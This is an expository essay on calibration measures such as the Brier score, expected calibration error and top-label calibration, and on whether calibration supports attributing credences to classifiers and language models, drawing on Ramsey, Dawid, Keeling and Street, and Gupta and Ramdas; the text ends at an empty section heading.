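# Which calibration measure matters for attributing credences to classifiers and language models

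## Credences, predicted probabilities and calibration

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities that a forecaster or computer system gives and how often the events occur. Meteorologists were checking their rain forecasts this way by 1920, and machine learning researchers now do much the same with image classifiers and language models. When the probabilities match the frequencies well, people often go further and describe the model as "70% confident" in an answer, a phrase they would otherwise use for a person's state of mind. How far good calibration supports that description depends on which definition of calibration is used. There are several precise definitions, and the simplest applies to yes/no questions.

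### Credences

One person may be nearly sure that it will rain in Denver tomorrow, while another thinks rain is about as likely as not. Saying only whether each person believes it will rain loses this difference. Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence, or degree of belief, and measure it from 0 to 1. In the convention of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Her credence in no rain should then be 0.2, because credences in mutually exclusive and exhaustive possibilities should sum to 1. A person can violate this rule, for example by having a credence of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain. Most philosophers in the Bayesian tradition would say that she has made a mistake, but they would not deny that she has credences.

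Credences are also linked to action. For a person with a credence of 0.8 in rain, $80 is roughly an acceptable price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. The encyclopedia offers this only as a simplified version of the link, since a person who hates gambling may refuse the ticket at any price, but the ordinary idea of credence includes some link of this kind. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe credences as mental states that, together with how much a person values the possible outcomes, causally explain what the person does.

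### What classifiers and language models put out

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed list of answers. For each case, many classifiers give a vector of probabilities, with one number for each answer and the numbers summing to 1. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, use the example of a program that identifies irises. For one flower it might give 0.7 to the species setosa, 0.1 to versicolor and 0.2 to virginica. The chosen answer is normally the one with the highest number, here setosa. If there are only two possible answers, one number is enough, because the other is 1 minus that number. The last step of the calculation typically rescales the numbers so that they sum to 1, whereas a person might have to take care to make their probabilities add up.

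A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In that respect it is a classifier with one class per token. To produce text, a program picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again. In Keeling and Street's example, a model asked who directed the film *Fight Club* may produce "David" and then, on the next run, "Fincher". The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. If "David" had probability 0.90 and "Fincher", given "David", had 0.95, the whole answer would have probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855.

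That 0.855 is the probability of a string of text. It is not obviously a probability that Fincher directed the film, and a model's output contains no number with that label. Researchers who want one for a language model generally take one of these three:

- Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of an answer, for instance 0.75 on "True" after a prompt asking whether it is true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*.
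- Answer frequency is the share of repeated samples in which the model gives a particular answer, for instance "David Fincher" in 95 runs out of 100.
- Stated confidence is the probability that the model writes out when a prompt asks for one, for instance "75%".

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn against substituting one confidence score for another, since a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. Which of the two is better calibrated can also depend on the text placed before the answer. When Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, changed only that text in measuring the answer's token probability, the better calibrated score switched in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Some methods also combine scores. *On the Pitfalls of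 Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that samples several answers and averages the stated confidence of the samples that gave the most common answer. A report that a language model "is calibrated" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which confidence score was evaluated.

### Calibration for a yes/no question

The standard illustration is weather forecasting. Suppose a meteorologist gives a 0.7 probability of rain for a particular day. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) point out in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* that nobody can tell from that day alone whether 0.7 was the right number, whether or not it rains. But one can collect all the days on which she said 0.7 and check whether it rained on about 70% of them, then do the same for every other number she uses.

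In symbols, let X stand for a case drawn at random from some population, such as a day's weather data. Let h(X) be the probability of "yes" that the forecaster or program gives for that case, and let Y be 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no. Then h is calibrated if, for every value q that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | h(X) = q) = q.

The vertical bar means "among cases where". Among cases where the forecast is q, the event happens in a fraction q.

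The definition applies to a population of cases, not to a single forecast. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) notes that a single forecast of 0.7 misses by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it does not, so no single forecast can match its outcome exactly unless it is 0 or 1. Ten forecasts of 0.7, taken together, match perfectly if the event happens in seven of the ten cases. The UK Met Office used to tell the public that a dry day after an 80% forecast of rain does not make the forecast wrong, and that the test is a long run of days with that forecast (reproduced in Silva Filho and colleagues).

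A small sample gives only weak evidence about calibration in the population. Silva Filho and colleagues also reprint a table of 123 rain forecasts that Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920. On 15 occasions the forecast lay between 40% and 49%, and it rained on 8 of them, or 53%. The forecasts may have been too low, but if the chance of rain had been exactly 45% each time, independently, 8 or more wet days out of 15 would still occur about one time in three.

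The definition of calibration does not assume that each day has a "true" chance of rain, and Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), regards this as an advantage. Forecasters could speak of the true probability for a particular day only if they agreed on which days count as identical in all relevant respects, and he doubts that they could. He treats the number a weather forecaster announces as a degree of belief, given what the forecaster knows at the time, and calibration compares many such numbers with what happened. Because the definition does not refer to true chances, a forecaster can be calibrated while ignorant of a good deal. If it rains on seventy of a hundred days that all had a forecast of 0.7, those forecasts are calibrated even if a better informed colleague could have told the wet days from the dry ones in advance.

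Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who states the long-run frequency of rain every day. If it rains on 30% of days in the long run, she always says 0.3, without checking the weather, and is perfectly calibrated. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a more surprising result, that a forecaster can follow a partly random procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, note that some such procedures are extremely simple, and that anyone who relied on one would be ignoring whatever she knew about the weather.

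These cases show that calibration can come from very different sources. The guaranteed procedure, in particular, achieves it without relying on any view about tomorrow. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence about where a number came from. The cases do not show, however, that calibrated numbers fail to be credences. A person who knows only that the long-run frequency of rain is 0.3 should presumably have a credence of 0.3 in rain, and the only defect of that credence is that it is uninformed.

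### The Brier score and its two parts

A measure that also takes account of knowledge has been available since 1950. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way of marking weather forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to announce something other than what they thought. His score is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome. In the form now usual for yes/no questions, with N cases, forecasts h₁ to h_N and outcomes y₁ to y_N equal to 1 or 0,

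Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (hᵢ − yᵢ)².

The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. Brier's original version adds the squared distances for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by reporting her actual credence. Suppose her credence in rain is p and she announces r. She then expects a penalty of p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which equals (r − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on r. It is zero when r = p and grows as r moves away from p in either direction. With a credence of 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.21 if she announces 0.7, 0.25 if she announces 0.9 and 0.30 if she announces 1.

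So the rule gives a person a reason to report a credence she already has. Silva Filho and colleagues observe that neural networks are often trained with another proper scoring rule, the logarithmic one, as the penalty. But this training pushes a network's output probabilities towards the frequencies in the data whether or not the network has any credence to report.

The Brier score is the sum of two parts, and lower is better for both. Both are computed by grouping cases that have the same forecast. The calibration part is the average squared difference between each group's forecast and how often the event happened in that group. The other part, which statisticians call refinement, is the average variance of the outcomes within the groups. It is low when the days in each group are nearly all wet or nearly all dry, so it measures how well the forecaster tells cases apart.

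Foster and Hart give an example in which it rains every other day. Three forecasters come out as follows.

| Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

Two of the three forecasters are perfectly calibrated, although one knows whether it will rain each day and the other knows only that it rains on half of all days. The third, who says 75% or 25%, is miscalibrated, because it always rains when she says 75% and never when she says 25%. Anyone planning a picnic should still prefer her forecasts to those of the calibrated forecaster who says 50% every day.

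Most real forecasters are penalized on both parts of the Brier score. Suppose one says 0.8 on five days, of which three turn out wet, and 0.1 on another five, of which one does. The frequencies in the two groups are 0.6 and 0.2. The forecasts miss these by 0.2 and 0.1, so the calibration part is the average of the squared misses, 0.04 and 0.01, which is 0.025. The variances inside the groups are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which average to 0.20. The Brier score is the sum, 0.225. A colleague who said 0.4 on all ten days would have been perfectly calibrated, since four of the ten were wet, but would have scored 0.24, which is slightly worse.

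Once the results are in, anyone can also repair her calibration by replacing each 0.8 in her record with 0.6 and each 0.1 with 0.2. This reduces the calibration part to zero but leaves the refinement part at 0.20, because the changes add no information about which days are wet. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone, though they add that calibration remains useful to people who act on forecasts. But if rain were as unpredictable as a fair coin, no forecaster could expect a Brier score below 0.25 in the long run. A high score may therefore reflect a hard subject as much as a poor forecaster, and scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable.

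Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that the split holds for every proper scoring rule, not just the squared one, and that forecasts calibrated by the squared measure are also calibrated by every bounded proper rule. Comparisons of refinement, however, can depend on the rule. They construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom does at least as well as the other under the Brier score but worse under a different proper rule. The choice of rule can therefore change which forecaster counts as better informed, even though it does not change who is perfectly calibrated on yes/no events.

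With three or more possible answers, that second question can be asked in three ways. For the iris with 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, we can check whether species chosen with a probability of 0.7 are correct 70% of the time, whether the probabilities are calibrated for each species separately, or whether the whole vector is calibrated at once. Lane, who counts 82 major metrics for the calibration of classifiers and object detectors, reports that checking only the chosen answer is the most common form. Someone who says that a model has credences may well mean credences in all the answers, including the ones it did not choose, so the most common check may not measure the kind of calibration that their claim needs.

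## What a credence attribution claims, and where calibration enters

To say that a model has a credence of 0.7 that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* is to say that 0.7 measures its confidence in that particular proposition, not just that it produced the number. A model might give 0.7 to a related proposition, such as that the word "David" comes next in the text, that most people would answer "Fincher", or that the answer it has just given is correct, and give a different number to the proposition about the film. A credence of 0.7 is also different from a belief that the chance is 0.7. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a person with a credence of 99% that Paris is in France has a very strong belief about Paris, not a belief about chances.

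The number should also mean the same from one proposition to the next. If a model has a credence of 0.7 about the film and 0.7 about rain in Denver, it is equally confident of both, and a ticket that pays $100 if the proposition is true should be worth about the same for either. The numbers for related propositions should fit together, at least roughly. If the model gives 0.7 to Fincher being the film's only director, it should give at most 0.3 to Quentin Tarantino having directed it. The credence should also help explain what the model does, such as whether it hedges, looks the answer up or prefers one bet to another. If the model would behave exactly the same with 0.2 in place of 0.7, there is little reason to call the number its degree of belief.

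None of this is about how often the model is right, so anyone who holds that credence attributions require calibration is adding a condition and needs an argument for it.

### Measuring a credence or eliciting a number

A researcher could avoid these commitments by using "confidence" loosely, but Keeling and Street argue that most researchers who attribute confidence to language models mean it literally. They consider two looser meanings of "the model is 75% confident". It might be shorthand for a token probability, but researchers attribute confidence in propositions about films and logical inferences, not just propositions about which token comes next. Or it might be shorthand for a useful number that engineers can extract from the model, whether or not that number corresponds to anything the model believes.

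This second possibility rests on a distinction between measuring credences and eliciting calibrated numbers. An engineer who wants users to know how far to trust an answer needs only a number that matches the frequency of correct answers, whatever is going on inside the model. But a researcher who wants to know how confident the model is can fail even with perfectly calibrated numbers. Keeling and Street observe that researchers in this field often want honest models, ones that report their own confidence faithfully, and that some of these researchers draw the distinction themselves. For example, Stephanie Lin and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. Because the argument depends on researchers' stated purposes, it does not cover papers meant only to flag unreliable answers, which can do without credences.

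Keeling and Street add the metaphysical claim that language models plausibly have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive. They set aside models' self-reports, because training makes models reproduce the way people talk. They see more promise in asking whether credences explain what models can do. A model that moves through a simulated environment by text commands and then describes its layout may be able to do so because it has degrees of confidence about the layout, or because it uses statistical patterns in language. Probes, which are small programs trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true, do better than chance, so the activity carries information about truth. But desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth would carry it too, and even a belief-like state need not come in degrees.

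Their epistemic claim is that the usual techniques may miss a model's credences even if it has them. One reason is a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. A model first computes a raw score x for each token in its vocabulary, and a formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose that only "Yes" and "No" matter and that at T = 1 the model gives "Yes" 0.75. At T = 0.5 the same scores give 0.90, and at T = 2 they give 0.63. The model itself has not changed. If its credence is a fact about the model, at most one of these numbers can be right. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature at which the developers trained the model, normally 1, since that choice is at least not arbitrary. They add that nobody has yet explained why answer frequencies should reveal credences even at that temperature, and they find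 no satisfactory rule for getting from probabilities of tokens to credences in propositions.

### What sort of thing a credence is

Whether an attributed credence is correct depends on what credences are. Mentalists hold that they are real states of the agent that help to cause its behaviour. Behaviourists regard them as a way of summarising the agent's choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, then exactly one credence function represents the agent as maximising expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent takes them to be). On the behaviourist account, an agent that is indifferent between $100 if it rains and a lottery ticket with a 70% chance of $100 has a credence of 0.7 in rain, whatever its internal states are.

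Frank Ramsey took both positions within three years. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), he interpreted degrees of belief psychologically. In a 1929 postscript, "Probability and Partial Belief", he abandoned this and interpreted probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute credences to language models must have the mentalist account in mind. These researchers rarely cite a model's choices as evidence, and they hope its credences will give them insight into its processing, which a mere summary of its choices could not provide.

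Interpretationists agree with behaviourists that behaviour is what matters, but they look for the best overall explanation of it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, trace this view to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. As they describe it, a system has beliefs and desires if it behaves in sufficiently complex ways that beliefs and desires explain best. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote them. We therefore have to attribute beliefs and desires together. For example, we can't infer that a woman who takes an umbrella expects rain unless we assume that she wants to stay dry.

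Goldstein and Levinstein think agents that write software have strengthened the interpretationist case for language models. Such an agent splits a task into parts, writes code, runs tests and changes its plan when a test fails, and it is natural to describe it as having beliefs about the code. But the user sets its goals, and its tendencies vary with the wording of the prompt, so they may be too disjointed to count as one set of desires. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

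Mentalists hold that an agent's credences depend on what causes its behaviour, and behaviourists hold that they depend on what it chooses. Neither view makes credences depend on how often the agent is right. Interpretationists often add a principle of charity, under which the interpreter treats the agent as mostly right, or at least mostly reasonable. Of the three accounts, interpretationism therefore most easily gives calibration a role in attributing credences.

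### Four criteria for language models

An experimenter can find out a person's credences by offering the person bets or paying them according to their Brier score. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that these older methods are hard to apply to a language model, which cannot receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can inspect and alter everything inside a model, which they cannot do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth and propose four criteria, all matters of degree, for calling it belief-like.

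Accuracy requires the representation to be right about things the model should know, because true beliefs are supposed to explain part of the model's success. If the representation comes in degrees, it should do well by a proper scoring rule. Coherence requires the degrees to roughly obey the laws of probability and to stay the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. Otherwise, it would be hard to say what the model's view of anything was. Uniformity means that a researcher can read the representation in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. This matters because a method that works across subjects can be used where nobody knows the right answers. The last criterion, use, requires the model to draw on the representation as it would on a belief when producing its output. Researchers can test for this by altering the representation and checking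 whether the model's answers get worse.

Accuracy is the criterion closest to calibration, but a proper score also rewards telling true sentences from false ones. A representation that gave every sentence the same number could be calibrated without explaining anything about the model's success. Herrmann and Levinstein mention calibration only in a footnote, as a possible extra. They suggest including claims that no model could know, such as "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even." Presumably a good representation would give that claim a number near 0.5.

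They also argue that no single criterion is enough. Researchers can test accuracy only on questions with settled answers, and on those "true" tends to coincide with "true and easy to check online". In their earlier work, probes that had scored over 80% on simple statements fell to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated ones. Coherence has the same weakness, since what most people in the West believe may also form a fairly coherent set. So does calibration on a set of questions with known answers. It can show that a number matches the frequency of truth on those questions, but not that the number is about truth rather than something that coincides with it there.

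### Is calibration part of having a credence?

The claim that credence attribution requires calibration can mean three things. The first is that calibration is part of what having a credence is, so a system with badly calibrated numbers has no credences. The second is that calibration is needed as evidence that a system has credences. The third is that calibration sets the scale, by determining which of many possible numbers is the system's credence.

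A calibration requirement, taken as a claim about what credences are, has trouble with someone who is miscalibrated in good faith. Suppose a doctor trained at a clinic where 60% of patients with a certain rash had a certain infection. She moves to a town where only 20% do, and nobody tells her. When she sees a patient with the rash, she has a credence of 0.6 in the infection and starts treatment, because she thinks treatment is worthwhile whenever the infection is more likely than not. Her credences about rashes are badly calibrated in the new town, but if we denied that they were credences, we could no longer explain why she treats these patients.

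In *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, Schwarz applies a similar test to a different proposal, that having a credence of x in a proposition is believing that the evidence supports it to degree x. We can make sense of a person who accepts bets on a proposition and says she is confident of it, while judging that the evidence for it is poor. If the proposal were true by definition, that description would make no sense. Even Rudolf Carnap, who thought that credences should ideally match evidential support, was stating a norm, not a definition. The doctor's case suggests that calibration is also at most a norm.

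An interpretationist can reply that one misjudged rash is beside the point, and argue as follows:

1. A system has certain credences only if the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns them to it.
2. The best interpretation makes the system largely right about the world.
3. For degrees of belief, being largely right includes being roughly calibrated.
4. So no system has credences that are badly calibrated overall.

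This rules out only wholesale miscalibration, so it is compatible with what happened to the doctor, who is presumably right about thousands of everyday matters. Davidson would accept the second premise, since he held that an interpreter has to begin by assuming that the other person is a "believer of truths". David Lewis's version of charity, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, would instead have us ascribe even errors to a person if we would have made the same errors with that person's evidence and training. If someone had always fed a system misleading evidence, the best interpretation on Lewis's principle might well give it credences that are badly calibrated almost everywhere.

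Herrmann and Levinstein grant that reasonableness is a philosophically tenable alternative to accuracy. They prefer accuracy because reasonableness is hard to test and true beliefs explain success better. These are good reasons to look for accurate representations first, but they do not show that inaccurate ones could not be credences.

The third premise is weaker still. Charity starts with obvious questions, such as whether there are chairs in the room or whether it is raining. A speaker can be right about nearly all of these and still be so overconfident about everything difficult that only half of what she believes to degree 0.7 is true. Charity therefore gives some support to requiring broad accuracy on plain matters, but not to requiring that her credences match the frequencies at every level of confidence.

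Calibration could have a more modest role, as a standard for judging credences rather than a requirement for having them. Hofweber and colleagues hold that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. A false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. But a false belief is still a belief, and a badly calibrated set of credences might likewise be defective and still be a set of credences. A state would then be a credence because it is supposed to fit the facts, and a calibration score does not establish that it is. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the states of a model trained only to predict text are supposed to fit the text, and that further training for truthfulness can change this. They acknowledge the difficulty that human raters reward what they believe to be true.

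### Is calibration evidence of credences?

An argument that uses calibration as evidence that a model has credences has to compare two possibilities. Suppose the model's numbers match the frequencies on many new questions. We would expect this match if the model had sensibly formed credences and the numbers expressed them. On this argument, the match would be surprising if the model had no credences, so it is evidence that the model has them.

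It is doubtful that a match between a system's probabilities and the observed frequencies would be surprising if the system had no credences. Forecasters can achieve such a match by repeating the long-run frequency or by using a partly random procedure, engineers can adjust a model's numbers afterwards, and a model may imitate calibrated people.

Some of these explanations can be checked. A model that gives high numbers to questions it gets right and low numbers to questions it gets wrong is not just repeating an average. Developers can say whether they adjusted the numbers. Imitation is harder to rule out. Training is a different case, because it can explain calibration even if the model has credences. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the goal of a process does not determine how a system comes to meet it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people track the truth in many areas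 because doing so helps. Training that penalises bad predictions might likewise have produced credences in a model. Calibration does not show whether it did, so its value as evidence depends heavily on what researchers have learned by other means, especially about use.

Poor calibration is not strong evidence against having credences either. The doctor has credences, but they are poorly calibrated because she formed them in the wrong town.

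### Does calibration fix the scale?

Schwarz remarks that measuring credences from 0 to 1 is a convention, and that the numbers represent something that is not itself numerical. He is attracted to the view that this is comparative confidence, being more confident of one thing than of another, though he thinks an account of it will have to bring in dispositions to act. If so, we need to choose which numbers to use. The question arises for language models because, in the temperature example, 0.63, 0.75 and 0.90 all came from the same scores. Suppose the numbers at temperature 2 are calibrated, so that 63% of the claims to which the model gives 0.75 at temperature 1 and 0.63 at temperature 2 are true. Someone might then propose that the model's real credence in these claims is 0.63. They could argue that the model has states that rank propositions by confidence, and that many scales preserve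 this ranking. They would add that a credence scale should be one on which 0.63 goes with being right 63% of the time, and that only the calibrated scale meets this condition.

But then nobody could be overconfident, because whenever an agent's numbers were too high, we would conclude that we had chosen the wrong scale. The proposal would also change the doctor's credence from 0.6 to 0.2, which would not explain why she treats these patients, since she thinks treatment is worthwhile only if a patient is more likely than not to be infected. And her credence would depend on where she works, dropping from 0.6 at the clinic to 0.2 in the new town although nothing about her had changed.

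Besides calibration, an agent's choices could fix a scale, and so could the relations among its credences. For example, an agent might give 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three exclusive answers A, B and C, and 0.5 to "B or C". If we sharpen every number by the rule p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which is what halving the temperature does to a yes/no question, each proposition and its negation still sum to 1. But B falls to about 0.16 and C to about 0.06, while "B or C" stays at 0.5, so the numbers for B and C no longer add up to the number for "B or C". The original numbers do, and we can see this without checking any answers. As Schwarz explains, if an agent's comparisons of confidence satisfy certain formal constraints, exactly one probability measure represents them, which would leave no choice of scale to settle by calibration.

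Hofweber and colleagues fix the scale in another way, without using calibration. They define a model's credence in a proposition as the probability that it says yes to the proposition, divided by the probability that it says yes or no. This definition may not be correct, but a defender of the calibrated scale would need a reason to prefer that scale to this one. When a model provides only a ranking, with no choices or related judgments to constrain the numbers, putting them on a calibrated scale is a sensible convention for the people who use them. Doing so elicits a useful number, in Keeling and Street's terms, but does not measure a credence.

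### Ramsey on habits of opinion

If calibration is a norm for credences, it must evaluate something other than a single credence. In "Truth and Probability", Ramsey held that the human mind works largely by general habits, and that we can praise or blame an opinion according to the habit that produced it. His example is a person who concludes, whenever he sees a yellow toadstool, that it is unwholesome. Ramsey says this person's degree of belief should in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Tang (2025), in *Ramsey’s Reliabilism*, reads this as an early theory of when a degree of belief is reasonable. It is not a theory of what it takes to have one, since the person in the example has a degree of belief whatever the proportion is.

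Ramsey cares about the proportion for a practical reason. Suppose 3 in 10 yellow toadstools are unwholesome, and a person loses 4 points by eating a bad one and 1 point by throwing away a good one. Someone whose degree of belief is 0.1 that a toadstool is unwholesome expects to lose 0.4 by eating it and 0.9 by throwing it away, so he eats it. Over ten toadstools he loses 12 points, while someone whose degree of belief is 0.3 throws them all away and loses 7. The first person may do better on a single occasion, but he does worse if he keeps the habit. His 0.1 is still a credence, despite being miscalibrated, because it explains why he eats the toadstools.

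Tang stresses that Ramsey's standard is the actual frequency, not the known one. The doctor's habit therefore does badly when judged by the patients in her new town, though she is not at fault. Tang also notes that calibration alone is not enough to justify a degree of belief, because someone who always goes by the long-run frequency of rain may be ignoring clear evidence of a storm. To fix this, Tang requires that the degree of belief match the frequency given the grounds on which the person holds it, and that no fuller set of grounds available to the person would give a different frequency.

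Even for the toadstool habit, we have to choose which cases to count. If most of the unwholesome yellow toadstools grow where nobody sees them, the proportion that are unwholesome can be high among all yellow toadstools but low among those people find. Anyone who tests a classifier or language model has to make similar choices, and the definitions of calibration differ in which cases they count.

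Which proposition does the definition test? For the iris with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, it might be that the flower is a setosa, or only that the program chose the right species. Does the definition use the program's own numbers, or numbers that somebody adjusted afterwards to fit the frequencies? And does it test the 0.7 by itself, or together with the 0.1 and the 0.2?

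## Calibration of the chosen answer

The simplest check on the iris program ignores the 0.1 and the 0.2. We collect all the flowers for which its highest probability was 0.7, whichever species it chose, and see whether it chose correctly for 70% of them. To state this exactly, let c(X) be the answer the program chooses for case X, h(X) the probability it gives to that answer, and Y the correct answer. The program is confidence calibrated if

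P(Y = c(X) | h(X)) = h(X).

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues introduced this definition as "perfect calibration" in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). It is appealing partly because it reduces a question with many possible answers to the yes/no question of whether the program got this case right. The definition for rain forecasts then applies, with "the answer is right" in place of "it rains".

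The usual measure of how far a program falls short is its expected calibration error, or ECE. For each level of confidence, take the gap between that confidence and the accuracy at that level, and then average the gaps over all cases:

ECE = E | P(Y = c(X) | h(X)) − h(X) |.

Suppose a program gives its chosen answer a confidence of 0.9 in half of all cases and 0.6 in the other half, and is right in 70% of the first half and 80% of the second. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.2 in each half, so the ECE is 0.2. Average confidence and overall accuracy are both 75%, so comparing only those averages would not reveal the miscalibration. ECE as defined here describes the whole population of cases, so researchers have to estimate it from a sample, usually with a biased method.

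### Adding the answer to the condition

Confidence calibration pools all the cases that have the same confidence, even if the program chose different answers for them. Gupta and Ramdas object that in practice nobody receives a probability without an answer. A patient told that she has disease D with probability 0.6 wants to know what fraction of the people told "disease D, 0.6" have disease D. Confidence calibration concerns how often the diagnosis is correct among everyone told "0.6", whatever disease the program named.

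Gupta and Ramdas therefore propose top-label calibration, which takes account of the chosen answer as well as the confidence:

P(Y = c(X) | c(X), h(X)) = h(X).

The top-label error is also the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but accuracy is calculated separately for each combination of answer and confidence. To show how far the two errors can differ, they invent an example in which half of all patients are type a and half are type b.

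| Patient type | Diagnosis | Probability given | How often the diagnosis is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Disease 1 | 0.6 | 20% |
| b | Disease 2 | 0.6 | 100% |

The program gives every patient a 0.6 and is right in 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6 of all cases, so its ECE is 0. Its top-label error is 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |1.0 − 0.6| = 0.4. The program is overconfident by 0.4 about disease 1 and underconfident by 0.4 about disease 2, and these errors cancel when the patients are pooled. Pooling cannot create gaps between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is never larger than the top-label error, and a top-label calibrated program is always confidence calibrated.

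The names for these notions are not settled, so readers should check the formula. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, use "top-label calibration error" for a measure of confidence calibration, and *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) still uses "top-label calibration" in that older sense. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, criticize the "perplexing variety of names" and introduce another, "class-wise confidence calibration", for Gupta and Ramdas's notion. If only the confidence appears after the vertical bar, the formula defines confidence calibration.

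Gupta and Ramdas found a milder version of their example in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2016. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and grouped the 10,000 test images by confidence. For images with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence was 0.545 and accuracy was very close to that. But among these images, the network was right only about 20% of the time when it chose one class and about 90% of the time when it chose another.

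Those two percentages probably rest on few images, so some of the contrast may be chance. Nearly 92% of the test images had confidence of at least 0.9, which leaves about 800 for the eight other non-empty groups, or roughly ten per class in each group. Among the images with confidence of at least 0.9, the contrast was smaller but better supported. The gap was about 0.01 overall and about 0.05 for one chosen class, which accounted for roughly 8% of all test images.

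Across four networks of that period, the top-label error was often two to three times the ECE, depending on the network and on how finely Gupta and Ramdas grouped the confidences. The ratio for the whole population may well be lower, because dividing the same images by class leaves fewer in each group, and small groups tend to inflate the estimated error.

### "My answer is right" and "this is disease 1"

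If we treat the program's numbers as credences, confidence calibration tests them as credences in "the answer I give is right", and top-label calibration tests them as credences in propositions such as "this is disease 1". When the program diagnoses a patient with disease 1, these propositions are both true or both false. A doctor who knows that she has diagnosed disease 1 should therefore have the same credence in both. She would be incoherent if she were 60% confident that her diagnosis is right but only 20% confident that the patient has disease 1.

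Someone who does not know which answer was chosen can still have a credence that it is right. A student leaving an exam may be 60% confident that she got question 4 right without remembering what she wrote. If a hospital manager sees a list of confidences with the diagnoses removed, and knows only that the program gave a patient's diagnosis 0.6, then 0.6 is a sensible credence that the diagnosis is right, even in Gupta and Ramdas's example.

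Credences in "my answer is right" are a form of self-assessment, and they can be worth attributing to a system that acts on them, for example by answering when its confidence is high and passing the case to a person when it is low. Suppose the diagnostic program gains one point for a correct diagnosis, loses one for a wrong diagnosis and gets nothing for passing. At a confidence of 0.6, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points per patient, so it diagnoses everyone, and it does average 0.2. But a program whose confidence matched the reliability of each diagnosis would pass whenever it was about to name disease 1, and would average 0.5. Even for self-assessment, then, confidence calibration is a low standard for a system that has access to its own answers.

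The more serious mistake is to conclude from a low ECE that the program's credences about particular diseases are calibrated. Suppose the treatment for disease 1 is worthwhile only if the patient is more likely than not to have the disease. Anyone who relies on the 0.6 will treat every type a patient, and four out of five of those patients will not have it. The program might still have a credence of 0.6 in disease 1, as the doctor who moved to a new town had a credence of 0.6 in the infection, but its ECE of 0 is no evidence that this credence is a good one.

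Researchers can rarely test top-label calibration for a language model that answers open questions, because few questions share any given answer, such as "David Fincher". In a multiple-choice test many questions have the answer "B", but "B" stands for a different claim each time. Grouping the cases by letter could reveal a bias towards one letter, but it would not test the model's credence in any particular claim. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, therefore understandably concentrates on confidence calibration. But a low ECE on such questions would be equally likely to appear whether the model had credences about films and capital cities or only a general sense of when its answers tend to be right.

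Top-label calibration ignores the probabilities of the answers that a forecaster did not choose, so it can miss that one of them would have been a better choice. Resin and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who always gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The forecaster always chooses answer 1, which is correct 40% of the time, and so is top-label calibrated. But answer 2, which the forecaster gives a probability of 0.3, is correct 50% of the time.

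### Reporting the same confidence every time

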